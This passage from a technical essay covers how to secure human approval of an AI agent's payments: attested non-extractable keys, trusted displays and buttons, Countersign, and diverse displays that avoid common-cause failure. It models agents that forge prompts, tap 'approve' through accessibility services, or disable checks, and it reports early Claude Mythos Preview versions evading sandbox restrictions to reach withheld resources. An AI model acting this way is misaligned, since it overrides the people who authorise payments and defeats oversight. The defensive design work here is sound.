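With eight digits it falls to about 3 in 100,000. These figures are invented. Limiting the number of requests would also help. Breckenridge and colleagues leave a proof with actual probabilities to future work, so for now a designer has to calculate this part separately.

### How keys secure the link to the service

Messages between the device and the service usually cross the platform or the open internet, so the service can't directly observe whether a message came from the supervisor's device or from a program that imitates it. If the device signs its messages with a secret key stored inside it, the service can recognise them, which makes the channel from device to service authentic. If the device also holds a secret decryption key, the service can encrypt messages so that only the device can read them, which makes the channel from service to device confidential.

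Either an authentic channel to the service or a confidential channel from it is enough to enrol a device. With an authentic channel, the device generates a signing key and sends the service the matching verification key, vk. With a confidential channel, the service first sends the device a temporary signing key. The device then generates its own key pair, signs vk with the temporary key, and returns the result through the platform. The agent can't substitute its own vk because it never saw the temporary key.

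The service still needs evidence that the secret key is inside the device and that the agent doesn't have a copy. *Attestation* provides this evidence. The manufacturer installs its own key in the device at the factory. When the device generates a new key, it uses the factory key to sign a certificate about the new one. According to Google's *Key and ID attestation*, attestation on Android phones is used to determine whether hardware protects the key, what properties the key has, and which limits apply to its use.

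The service has to check that certificate. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to verify every signature in the certificate chain, confirm that the chain ends in Google's root key, and check each key against a list of revoked keys. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* adds a check that the certificate contains the challenge the issuer supplied, which prevents anyone from reusing an old certificate.

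Factory keys can leak. Google (2019) named accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction by an attacker as reasons to revoke them, and was replacing its revocation system because the old one was not flexible enough. Until a service learns that a factory key has leaked, it may accept certificates for devices that don't exist. A certificate also describes the device only at the moment of signing, so it does not rule out later tampering.

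Attestation only works for keys that the device generated itself. If the service generates a secret and sends it to the device, perhaps as a QR code on the platform's screen, no certificate can prove that the platform didn't keep a copy.

A certificate can also state whether the key is *extractable*, meaning that the user can take it out of the device. Many hardware wallets derive their keys from a list of words that the owner writes down to restore them on another device, so these keys are extractable by design. This is harmless if the supervisor is honest and keeps the list safe. But Breckenridge and colleagues also consider a supervisor who wants the agent to do the approving, perhaps out of laziness or to be able to blame the agent later. The table shows when the key satisfies Theorem 7 on the service's side.

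| Key in the device | Honest supervisor | Supervisor who hands approval to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attestation | Fails | Fails |
| Attested, extractable | Works | Fails |
| Attested, not extractable | Works | Works |

If the signing key can be extracted, the supervisor can give the agent a copy. The service then can't tell which of them signed, so a signed approval proves very little about who approved. The supervisor can disown any payment that goes wrong, and a supervisor who really didn't approve the payment can't prove it. Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol *strong* if it remains secure even if the supervisor tries to delegate in this way, and *weak* if it relies on the supervisor's honesty.

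A strong protocol matters most where a law or company rule requires a person to approve, because the signature is then evidence that a person did. A supervisor could still build a mechanical finger to press the button. Breckenridge and colleagues leave this possibility out of the model, and they argue that a supervisor who did this could hardly claim ignorance.

The rules for ordinary logins have changed in a similar way. According to NIST's *Change Log*, its highest assurance level used to require a hardware-based device and now requires a non-exportable key.

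### Enrolling the first device

Theorem 7 assumes one supervisor and one device, but a company must also establish whose device each one is. Attestation can show that a key is inside a genuine device, but not that the right person has the device. If someone colluding with the agent enrolled a genuine device under the supervisor's name, every certificate would still be valid.

The service therefore has to connect the device to the person by some other means. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest enrolling it from a login session that began before the agent gained control of the platform, or having the device collect biometric information and share it with the service. In their model, a physical place, such as a bank branch or an enrolment office, can also act as the trusted party. For the payments company, the simplest option is probably to have someone check the supervisor's identity in person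 and enrol the device by hand before the agent has access to the accounts. The supervisor could still lend the device to a colleague later, and only a biometric check at each approval would stop the colleague from using it to approve actions.

Additional devices are a weak point because people often enrol them from an existing account. NIST grades logins from level 1, the weakest, to level 3. In *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, Sakimura (2025) argues that the digital identity standard NIST released in July 2025 lets a user add a level 3 device after logging in at level 1, so somebody who has obtained the weaker login could add a strong device of their own. If a supervisor's account worked like this, the approval system would be only as secure as the level 1 login.

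### Loss, recovery and fallbacks

If nobody can extract a key from the supervisor's device, nobody can back it up either, so losing the device means losing the key. Countersign, the phone-based prototype by Breckenridge and colleagues, has no recovery procedure yet. They explain that any such procedure would have to repeat something like enrolment, either to create a new key or to restore an encrypted copy kept by a trusted party, such as the service. Recovery therefore needs as much care as the first enrolment, but it is likely to get less because it tends to happen in a hurry.

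Many services instead offer a fallback, such as a code by text message. Suppose the service accepts an approval if either the device's proof or the fallback's proof is valid:

Accept(m) = 1 if Verify_device = 1 or Verify_fallback = 1

If the agent can produce a valid fallback proof for a payment that the supervisor never approved, approval-binding fails, no matter how good the device is. This is true even if the supervisor needs the fallback only once in three years, because the agent can ask for it on any day.

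NIST advises services to encourage users to keep at least two separate means of logging in, so that recovery is rarely needed. Its examples of a spare include look-up secrets, which are reasonable for logging in but would be a poor choice for approving payments, because a general-purpose code isn't tied to any particular payment. A second approval device, enrolled as carefully as the first and kept in a safe, avoids this problem.

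Weak channels are still useful, because approval-binding restricts only approvals. The supervisor can report a lost device by ordinary telephone, and the service can cancel the device's key immediately. If the report is false, payments stop until someone enrols a device again, which is annoying but usually less harmful than a theft. A company that can't tolerate the wait can enrol a second supervisor with their own device.

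## Ways to build a display the requesting system cannot alter

The designer of an approval device has to decide which software draws the screen, which component receives the button press, and how the supervisor can recognise the trusted software when a prompt appears. The amount of code that has to be correct also matters. Engineers have built approval displays inside ordinary computers, inside phone processors and as separate devices, and the supervisor relies on something different in each case.

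### The trusted path as a security requirement

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protections for computer systems, covers the trusted path in entry SC-11, which myctrl.tools reproduces in *SC-11 Trusted Path*. The path between the user and the trusted parts of the system must be physically or logically isolated. Users must be able to open it themselves, at least when they log in or prove their identity again, but ordinary programs must not be able to.

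Login needs this protection because any program that can fill the screen can imitate the login page and collect the password. A common remedy is a *secure attention key*, a key combination that the operating system handles and never passes to other programs. Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows is the best-known example. A user who presses it and then sees a login page knows the operating system drew the page, because no other program received the keystrokes.

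The agent usually starts the approval process. It submits a payment, the service holds it, and a prompt appears while the supervisor is doing something else. Because the supervisor didn't press a key to open the prompt, the prompt itself has to show where it comes from. myctrl.tools' *SC-11(1) Irrefutable Communications Path* gives two ways to meet the extension of SC-11 that covers this case. The prompt can appear in an area of the screen that other applications can't access, or it can carry an identifier that they can't fake. A company could also tell its supervisors to treat every prompt only as a notice and to press the attention key to open the real request.

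The attention key works only if the operating system is intact. An agent that controls the operating system also controls what appears after Ctrl+Alt+Delete.

### Keeping windows apart on one computer

On many desktop systems, a program can open a window of any size, fill it with any text and put it on top of another program's window. An agent could therefore imitate the approval prompt, or cover the line of the real prompt that shows the account number.

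A small isolating window system is the only program that writes to the screen. Every other program draws into its own area of memory, and the window system copies the result into that program's frame. It also writes the name of the selected program in a strip along the edge of the screen, which no other program can cover, even one that fills the rest of the screen. The user's keystrokes and clicks go only to the selected window, and no program can read what another program draws or send clicks to it.

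In the payment example, the strip would show "Payment approval" while the genuine approval window is selected. The agent could still draw a perfect copy of that window, but the strip would then show "Payments agent". This helps only if the supervisor looks at the strip, and they may stop looking after a few hundred genuine prompts.

Such a window system can be short because it leaves fonts, menus and buttons to the other programs. But the trusted computing base also includes the kernel, the core of the operating system, which keeps the programs' memory apart, and the graphics driver, which handles the finished picture. If a short window system runs on a huge general-purpose kernel, the supervisor still has to trust that kernel, so the design makes most sense when the kernel is small too.

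### Why the screen and the button must be trusted together

A *FIDO2 security key* is a small device with a button but no screen, used for logging in to websites. The user plugs it into a computer or taps it against a phone. It stores its secret key in secure hardware, and only a person can press the button. Breckenridge and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it can't secure approvals, because the user relies on the computer to describe the action. In the payment example, the computer could show the account ending in 27 while the security key signs an order for the account ending in 81. The press and the signature would both be genuine, but the supervisor would have agreed to a different payment.

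Phones have had the same weakness. According to *Secure display for FIDO transaction confirmation* (2018), most devices that followed the FIDO standards lacked a trusted display, so the phone's operating system drew the transaction on the ordinary screen. The researchers demonstrated that users could confirm a different transaction from the one they saw.

Even with an accurate screen, an approval can't be trusted if the requesting system can press the button. Android's *accessibility services*, which help people who can't use a phone in the ordinary way, can read the contents of any app's window and can tap, swipe and type. AI agents that operate phones commonly use these services. An agent with this access could leave a truthful prompt unchanged and tap "approve" itself. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore count an input as trusted only if the agent can neither operate nor simulate it.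 Physical buttons on a separate device qualify, as does a fingerprint sensor that reports directly to secure hardware.

They work through every combination of display and input. The table shows which ones secure the supervisor's side of the channel.

| What the agent can do to the display | Input the agent can operate | Trusted button | Trusted keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter it and read it | No | No | Yes |
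| Alter it, but not read it | Yes, by code | Yes, by code | Yes |
| Read it, but not alter it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | Yes, by code | Yes | Yes |

The "by code" cells rely on approval by code, which doesn't need the button. The keypad column relies on approval by message. Most people would rather read five lines and press a button, which requires a display the agent can't alter and a button it can't press.

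### Screens drawn by a processor's secure mode

Many phone processors can run a second, much simpler operating system beside Android. *A Trusted-Hardware Backed Secure Payments Platform for Android* (Agarwal, 2021) describes this *trusted execution environment*, or secure mode. The hardware divides the memory and the processor's registers into two parts, and only the secure mode can use the protected part. A second screen would be impractical, so the secure mode takes control of the ordinary screen when needed and returns it afterwards. When the phone starts, the hardware checks the first program against a key that the manufacturer stored in read-only memory, and each program then checks the next.

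Android Protected Confirmation used this mode to draw approval prompts on phones with Android 9 or later. A payment would have gone like this:

1. The bank's app asks for confirmation of a message with the amount and the account.
2. The secure mode takes over the screen and draws the message.
3. The user reads it and confirms.
4. The secure mode signs the message together with a hash of what it displayed. The phone's hardware lets this signing key work only after such a confirmation.
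5. The bank checks the signature.

Android did not draw the message or receive the answer. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation*, the method gives high confidence that the user approved, even if somebody has compromised Android or its kernel.

The Android Open Source Project explains that if a phone used a physical button for approval, manufacturers had to ensure that no component under the Android kernel's control could drive the wire connected to it. Otherwise, Android could have faked a press. Manufacturers could use on-screen buttons instead, but they had to clean up the touch controller's state when the secure mode took it over. A press counted only if the user made it while the real prompt was active.

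The input is easy to neglect. Unplugged hosts the code for an Android confirmation dialog whose developers warn that its input method is not secure. They explain that the protocol would have to end in a trustworthy input device to be secure, but their version ends in an ordinary system service.

The supervisor also has to recognise the secure mode's screen, because Android can draw a copy. Agarwal notes that the phone needs a security indicator, which could be a small light that only the secure mode can switch on. A copied approval prompt does less damage than a copied login page, because pressing "confirm" on the copy doesn't unlock the signing key, but the copy could still display a PIN request. Protected Confirmation did not keep input confidential, so apps couldn't use it to collect PINs or passwords safely. Agarwal designed and built an extension that could collect them safely.

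Researchers at Bern University of Applied Sciences thought highly of the feature and knew of no other technology on ordinary phones that combined a trusted screen with hardware-protected keys and attested both. Their paper, *Android Protected Confirmation*, compares the feature to a shop's card terminal and suggests uses from shareholder votes to the control of medical devices.

Google's developers nevertheless deprecated Android Protected Confirmation. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* contains an explanation from Android's code history that the feature cost phone makers a lot to maintain and few app developers used it. Each phone model needed substantial display code of its own inside the secure mode, and the makers couldn't share one implementation. Breckenridge and colleagues also report maintenance cost and low use as the reasons.

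Maintaining a different program for every phone model would also have been a security problem, because each program would have run in the most sensitive part of the phone and somebody would have had to examine it.

App developers mostly relied on signing keys that work only after the user has given a fingerprint or similar proof. The Android developers describe this as less secure but more widespread. A fingerprint shows that the user was there, but the secure hardware receives no information about what was on the screen at the time.

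### Devices with their own screen

A separate device makes it easier for the supervisor to recognise the trusted software. Programs on the computer can open any number of false prompts, but those prompts appear on the computer's screen. The supervisor just has to remember to approve only what the device shows.

The Wultra Talisman is a USB device that banks and companies issue to their customers. It has a screen, buttons and a keypad. The service sends the device the data to be signed, which includes the details of the action, and the device displays those details. The user confirms by entering a PIN on the device, which then signs the details it displayed. The signing happens inside a *secure element*, a tamper-resistant chip like the one in a bank card, and the key can't leave that chip.

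Ledger's hardware wallets also contain a secure element, but the models differ in which chip controls the screen. On the Ledger Nano X, a second, ordinary chip manages the screen and buttons, and the secure element checks that chip's software each time the device starts. On the Ledger Flex and Stax, the secure element drives the touchscreen directly, so the owner has to trust one fewer chip. Ledger lists attacks that would defeat this protection, such as running unofficial software on the secure element or executing code that controls the display. This account comes from Ledger itself, but it shows fairly clearly what the owner has to trust.

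The apps on the device are also part of the trusted computing base, because the installed app determines what a Ledger device displays and signs. To approve an agent's payments with one, a company would need an app that receives the order, displays it in full and signs it after the user presses to approve. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that Ledger's current apps don't do this, although the hardware could.

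### A bank reader that failed

A separate screen does not guarantee secure approval. *Designed to Fail* (Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2012) examined a card reader with a screen and keypad that the Dutch bank ABN-AMRO had issued to its customers. The manufacturer called it "the most secure sign-what-you-see end-user device ever seen". Customers could connect the reader to their computer by USB. They entered their PIN, read the transfer details on the reader's screen and pressed OK, and their bank card then produced the proof of approval.

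Blom and colleagues refuted that claim in a real banking session. They showed that an infected computer could get a valid approval from the reader without the customer pressing OK. The customer saw the usual request for a PIN, and then the transfer details appeared for less than a second. Banks used the reader because they couldn't trust the customer's computer, but its designers gave that computer some control over when the reader signed. The reader itself did not check that the customer had agreed before it signed.

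Blom and colleagues suspect that the fault came from a feature that shows long transactions on several screens in a row. Pressing OK could then mean either "show the next part" or "sign", depending on the screen, and the reader relied on the computer to tell the two apart.

The reader was small and simple, yet it still had the fault. Blom and colleagues argue that thorough testing would inevitably have found the problem. The reader accepted only a few types of message and had only a few internal states, so a tester could have tried every type in every state. Anderson's third condition is that the mechanism be small enough to test completely, but this only helps if someone tests it. Blom and colleagues recommend that banks publish their protocols so that outsiders can review them.

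The bank responded promptly, and its supplier developed an improved reader for release in 2012. Updating the driver on customers' computers would not have fixed the fault, and millions of the old readers were in use.

Blom and colleagues separate two senses of "trusted display". In the narrow sense, whatever the screen shows is part of what the device signs. In the broad sense, the screen also shows only messages that come from the bank. A display trusted in the narrow sense is enough to protect an approval, because if the customer approves a false message, the device signs only that message. A display trusted in the broad sense also prevents criminals from using the screen to deceive people, for example by telling them to phone a false helpline.

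IBM's ZTIC, a USB device with a small screen and an input wheel, was trusted in the broad sense. It set up its own protected connection to the bank, and the computer only relayed the encrypted data. The device had to store keys and perform more cryptography, so it was more complex than the Dutch reader.

Volksbank, a German bank, used a simpler connection: its web page showed a flickering bar code, and the customer held a reader up to it. The reader displayed the transfer and a confirmation code, which the customer typed into the computer. Light travelled only from the screen to the reader, so the computer could send the transfer to the reader but couldn't read anything back. This took the customer a bit more work than using a cable.

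### Countersign: an ordinary phone as the approval device

Most supervisors already carry a phone, and Breckenridge and colleagues built Countersign to test whether that phone could serve as the approval device. A phone also runs dozens of other apps, and the agent might control any of them, so the service requires evidence about the phone before accepting its approvals.

On Android, the service sends the app a fresh random challenge during enrolment. The app generates a signing key in the phone's secure hardware and returns the public half with two pieces of evidence. The first is a key attestation, which certifies that the key can't leave the hardware, that the right app created it and that using it requires the user's authentication. The second is a signed verdict from Google's Play Integrity service on whether the phone is a certified device with an unmodified system and recent security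 updates, and whether the app is identical to the one in Google's store.

An approval then goes through these steps:

1. The service sends the request, and the Countersign app draws it on the screen.
2. The app tells Android to block other apps from drawing over it. At the moment of approval, it also checks that its own window is in front and that nothing covers it.
3. The supervisor reads the request and confirms with a fingerprint or another biometric. The sensor sends its reading to the secure hardware and not to Android, so other software can't imitate it.
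4. The secure hardware releases the key for one signature, and the app signs exactly the text it displayed.
5. The service checks the signature, along with a new integrity verdict for the phone.

An accessibility service can still read the screen, so the display isn't private. This doesn't matter here, because the agent can't alter the display or supply the fingerprint. An ordinary "approve" button on the touchscreen would not have been enough.

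The connection between the fingerprint and the text is the weakest part of the design. The secure hardware can confirm that a fingerprint matched, but not what the supervisor was reading. Only the app connects the two, and the app depends on Android. Breckenridge and colleagues would like Protected Confirmation back because its secure mode displayed the text and registered the button press itself.

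The iPhone version gives weaker guarantees. Apple's App Attest service certifies that a genuine copy of the app is running on a genuine Apple device, but it doesn't certify the state of the operating system, so it can't detect whether somebody has *jailbroken* the phone (removed Apple's restrictions on software). Keys from App Attest also can't require a face or fingerprint scan before each use. Countersign works around this with a second key that does require one, and signs that key's public half with the attested key. On Android, the hardware certifies the biometric requirement, but on the iPhone, the only evidence for it is the app's own claim. Preventing overlays is simpler on the iPhone, because apps there can't draw over each other at all.

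All this evidence describes the phone at a particular moment. Android checks its own system when the phone starts, so even a fresh verdict misses any later corruption of the kernel. If a supervisor restarts the phone every morning, an undetected change to its system can last at most about a day. Nothing renews the iPhone's check after enrolment, so a change to an iPhone enrolled two years ago could have gone undetected for two years.

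The service also depends on Google and Apple to issue the evidence, so nobody can enrol a phone if their servers are down. A hardware wallet relies on its maker's key only when the maker sets it up.

Countersign's core has 800 lines of code on the server and 150 in each phone app. These counts exclude the code that draws the approval screen, which the supervisor depends on. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a comparable system, ASU, in which the supervisor opens an approval page on their phone. ASU's server has about 5,600 lines and the page has another 610. The counts for the two systems cover different things, so they don't show that Countersign is seven times simpler.

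### Which existing products qualify

Breckenridge and colleagues applied their conditions to ten kinds of approval device. "Strong" again means that the approval stays secure even if the supervisor tries to hand the job to the agent, and "weak" means that it relies on the supervisor's honesty.

| Device | Screen the agent can't alter | Input the agent can't operate | Key held in the device | Result |
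|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman | Yes | Yes | Attested, not extractable | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Attested, not extractable | Strong |
| Ledger Flex or Stax with a purpose-built app | Yes | Yes | Attested, not extractable | Strong |
| Ledger Nano X with a key from the recovery words | Yes | Yes | Attested, extractable | Weak |
| FIDO2 security key without a screen | No | Yes | Attested, not extractable | Neither |
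| Countersign | Yes | Yes | Attested, not extractable | Strong |
| World app | Yes | No | Attested, not extractable | Neither |
| Push-approval app | Yes | Yes | Not attested | Neither |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | No | No | Not attested, extractable | Neither |
| Code by text message or email | No | No | No key | Neither |

The Ledger Nano X appears twice because its results differ depending on how it manages its key. Most Ledger apps use an extractable key.

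One-time codes are the weakest option, although they are very common. An authenticator app shows six digits but nothing about the action being approved, and the code is valid for any request in its time window.

Push-approval apps, which display a message such as "Approve this payment?" and wait for an answer, come closer. Breckenridge and colleagues took Duo Mobile as their example. They couldn't see its code, so they assumed in its favour that it signs what it displays and that the service requires a biometric. It still fell short, because the service receives only "allow" or "deny" from Duo and no evidence that the key is in a genuine app. The Android version would count as strong if the service trusted Duo to check the phone and report honestly, and if Duo did so. For companies that already use such an app, this might be the cheapest way to get a better approval channel, provided they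 switch off the fallbacks to text messages and phone calls.

The World app proves that its user is a unique human, and its makers offer it for approving the actions of AI agents. The app can show a description of the action, but its proof doesn't cover that text. Users normally confirm by tapping the screen, and other software on the phone could imitate the tap. The "yes" for the app's display is generous, because Breckenridge and colleagues grant it only for actions that the service has registered in advance.

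They classified the closed products mostly from documentation and rated their own prototype by their own criteria. Their "strong" rating for Countersign also assumes that the iPhone's operating system is intact. An outside test, like the one Blom and colleagues ran on the Dutch reader, would be better evidence.

### Whether a second device helps

Kodathala and colleagues measured no benefit from adding a second device. They compared two versions of their system. In one, the supervisor saw the approval screen on a phone, which signed the answer. In the other, trusted software drew the same screen on the computer where the agent ran, with no phone or signature.

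The tests covered 28 scripted attack scenarios, each with five kinds of simulated approver, including one that overlooks some details and one that often approves without reading. The two versions performed equally in 137 of the 140 combinations. They also performed equally on 609 cases from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for AI agents, each pairing an ordinary task with a malicious instruction.

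The three exceptions came from the "allow similar" option rather than from the phone itself. Only the phone version had this option, which let the approver approve later requests of the same kind. When the agent tried to extend such a permission to a different recipient, the option reduced the attack's success rate from 20 percent to zero for the approver who overlooks details, because the system automatically rejected the new recipient. For the careless approver, it raised the success rate from 30 to 70 percent, because one tick also approved later requests.

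Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent controls its whole computer, including everything on the screen. They prove that, under this assumption, no approval through that computer can be secure without a trusted device or something equivalent. Kodathala and colleagues' result seems to contradict this because they made the opposite assumption. Their simulated agents lied about their actions and sent altered requests but never tampered with the computer's display, so, as they admit, the computer's screen was as good as the phone "by construction".

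A small calculation shows how the two results fit together. Let *a* be the chance that a harmful request gets past the supervisor when the screen is accurate. Let *h* be the chance that the agent controls the display on its own computer, and *g* the chance that it controls the phone's. If a harmful request always gets through on a display that the agent controls, then the chances are

on the computer: h + (1 − h)a

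on the phone: g + (1 − g)a

and the phone reduces the risk by

(h − g)(1 − a)

Kodathala and colleagues set both *h* and *g* to zero, so the difference is zero however careful the supervisor is. Breckenridge and colleagues set *h* to 1 and *g* to zero, so the difference is 1 − a, the largest it can be. Real cases lie in between. If *h* were 5 percent, *g* 0.5 percent and *a* 10 percent, all invented values, a supervisor using the phone would stop about 4 more of every 100 harmful requests than one using the computer's screen.

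A company can estimate *h* from what its agent can do. If the agent runs on a remote server and can only send payment orders through a narrow interface, it has little chance of altering what the supervisor's screen shows. The result of Kodathala and colleagues then applies, and the money for phones or hardware devices is probably better spent on clearer approval screens. If the agent runs on the supervisor's own computer with access to the command line, or operates the browser in which the prompt appears, it may be able to answer the prompt itself or turn off the check. In those cases, the assumption of Breckenridge and colleagues is much closer to the truth.

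Restrictions on the agent lower *h* but don't bring it to zero. Breckenridge and colleagues cite early versions of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, which repeatedly got around the restrictions of the software they ran in and reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. None of these cases involved a forged approval screen, but an agent that can get around such restrictions might also be able to reach the approval screen.

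Kodathala and colleagues still see two reasons to use a second device: the agent's computer may be compromised, and the company may later have to prove to someone else that a person gave approval. The phone's signature is useful for the second purpose even if nobody ever tampers with a screen.

An approval screen is protected if the agent can't control it, which doesn't always require a second device. Android Protected Confirmation drew its prompt on the same phone as the software it guarded against. A second phone adds little protection if the agent can operate that phone too.

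## How independent the second display must be

A supervisor who compares the dashboard with the approval interface can only catch errors that affect one of them, so even an approval interface that the agent can't control adds little if a single fault can falsify both. The approval interface should therefore be *separately implemented*, meaning that different people write its software and it shares as little as possible with the dashboard. A mistake or malicious change in one program then doesn't automatically appear in the other.

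A second display running the same program protects the supervisor against a broken panel, because panels tend to break at different times. But both copies contain the same programming mistakes, so both will show the same wrong account number for the same order. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault or event makes several parts fail together. Engineers call identical spares *redundancy* and differently built ones *diversity*.

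### What two displays can share

Suppose the payments company has a dashboard and a handheld approval device. The table lists parts that the two might share.

| Shared part | What goes wrong | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Somebody changes the supplier's account number in the company's file | The same wrong number on both screens |
| Software library | A routine that prints amounts drops a digit | 4,000 euros instead of 40,000 on both screens |
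| Build system, which turns source code into finished programs | An intruder adds a change to everything it builds | Whatever the intruder chose, on both screens |
| Network | Somebody alters unsigned messages on their way to the displays | The same altered order on both screens |
| Administrator | Somebody steals the one account that can update both displays | Whatever the thief chose, on both screens |
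| Power supply | It fails | Two blank screens |
| Designer | The designer forgets that some orders are not in euros | "40,000" without a currency on both screens |

The power failure is the least harmful of these because the supervisor notices it and the order stays in the queue. The company can make a compromised network almost as harmless by having the service sign each action descriptor and the device check the signature. The network can then block an order but can't change it. The company therefore only has to separate the parts that could make both screens show the same false order, or give the device a way to check their output.

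Both displays depend on the request, since they have to describe the same order. If the service writes the descriptor incorrectly, every display that uses it will be wrong in the same way.

### Nuclear control rooms

In 1969, the predecessor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked reactor manufacturers to search their designs for common-cause failures. The NRC set a policy for digital safety systems in 1993. According to its *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, the main control room must have displays and manual controls that are independent of the plant's safety computer and diverse from it, so that operators can monitor the plant and start the critical safety functions by hand if the computer fails. The NRC's staff had also wanted this equipment to be safety grade and hardwired (connected by dedicated wires). The commissioners dropped the safety-grade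 condition and turned the hardwiring condition into general guidance.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the policy in May 2023, in SRM-SECY-22-0076. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) gives the new text, which still requires separate displays and controls. It explains that "independent and diverse" means unlikely to suffer the same common-cause failure. An applicant may propose a different approach if the plant would be equally safe.

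The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is guidance for the regulator's staff on reviewing applications. Operators must be able to carry out all the critical safety functions from the separate displays and controls, which must not be affected by a fault that disables the main system. In today's reactors, these functions include controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and keeping the containment sealed. The plant must also have written procedures for the manual actions, train its operators in them and demonstrate that people can perform the actions reliably.

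Under the guidance, the manual controls should also connect to the equipment downstream of anything the fault could affect. If a manual control sent its command through the failed computer, pressing it might do nothing. A payments company could easily make this mistake by sending a "refuse" button's message through the agent's own queue software instead of straight to the bank.

The NRC's reason for this is that nobody can test a digital system completely, apart from a few simple designs. Traditional analysis also can't predict how likely a common-cause failure is. Applicants therefore assume that a common-cause failure will happen and show that the plant can cope with it. If they calculate the risk, the most cautious method sets the probability of the failure to 1.

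In this guidance, "common-cause failure" refers only to hidden design defects, not to intrusions. A design can therefore meet the criteria even if one stolen administrator account could alter both the main system and its backup.

### Railway signals and wing flaps

Other industries have used pairs of separately written programs to control machinery. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a pair that Swedish State Railways used to switch points and control signals around Gothenburg. If the two programs disagreed, the signals turned red.

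When two programs disagree, comparing their outputs doesn't show which one is wrong, so the system needs a response that is safe in either case. Stopping the trains is usually safe on a railway, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the flaps and slats, which are movable surfaces on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold for longer than a set time, the system disconnected itself, and the crew could continue and land safely with backup procedures.

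A supervisor who refuses a payment because the two displays disagree is following the railway's rule, but that rule doesn't help if both programs make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson cite a report that engineers had found shared faults in about half of the redundant software systems in use in Europe.

### Programs that fail together

A system with three or more versions of a program can use the answer that most of them give. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a version from the same specification, and the system runs them all on the same input and takes the majority's answer. Predictions that such systems would be very reliable assumed that the versions fail independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson tested.

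Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the specification of a simple anti-missile program. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor, and also report 240 intermediate results. Each student wrote a version separately. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

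Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so chance can't explain it.

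The students made ordinary mistakes. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but doesn't work with a computer's limited precision. Each common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities, although the students had never worked together. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder and lead many people to make similar mistakes.

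Their published counts also give a rough estimate for a pair of displays. On average, two of the programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with fewer than one if their failures had been independent. So when an average program failed, any other given program failed on the same input about 2 percent of the time.

### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small and that students had written them casually, with too little testing. They expected a more disciplined process to remove most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also found no evidence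 that the critics had ever tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for independence, using 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, and also rejected it. Students wrote the programs in all of these experiments, so the results may not apply exactly to professional software.

One criticism that matters for displays is that Knight and Leveson should not have counted every joint failure, because a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions agree with each other. They replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. The critic's definition of failure probably fits payment approvals better, because the supervisor can see that two account numbers differ whether one is wrong or both are. Knight and Leveson's definition makes more sense for a reactor operator, who needs a correct reading in order to act.

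Programs that share some failures can still be worth combining. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three student programs that voted had an average failure rate of 0.00004, compared with 0.0007 for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been only about 0.000001. Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalysed the same data and suggested that several average versions may well be better than one good one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reviewed the field and found clear evidence of some gain but no agreement about its size. They add that it's hard to establish how reliable any particular diverse system is.

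AI coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the same kind of acceptance test. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake again concerned geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

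Changing the programming language made little difference. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs in each pair sometimes failed. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail did so on about 416 inputs on average, apparently because two of their three members shared a mistake and outvoted the third. A company that has AI agents write both of its displays can't assume the displays are independent just because it used two models or two languages.

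### Estimating shared failures

For a rough estimate, reliability engineers use the *beta-factor model*. Let *p* be the probability that one display is wrong for a given request, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause common to both displays. Both displays are wrong if the common cause occurs or if each fails separately:

P(both wrong) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 0.1, both invented, this gives

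0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001

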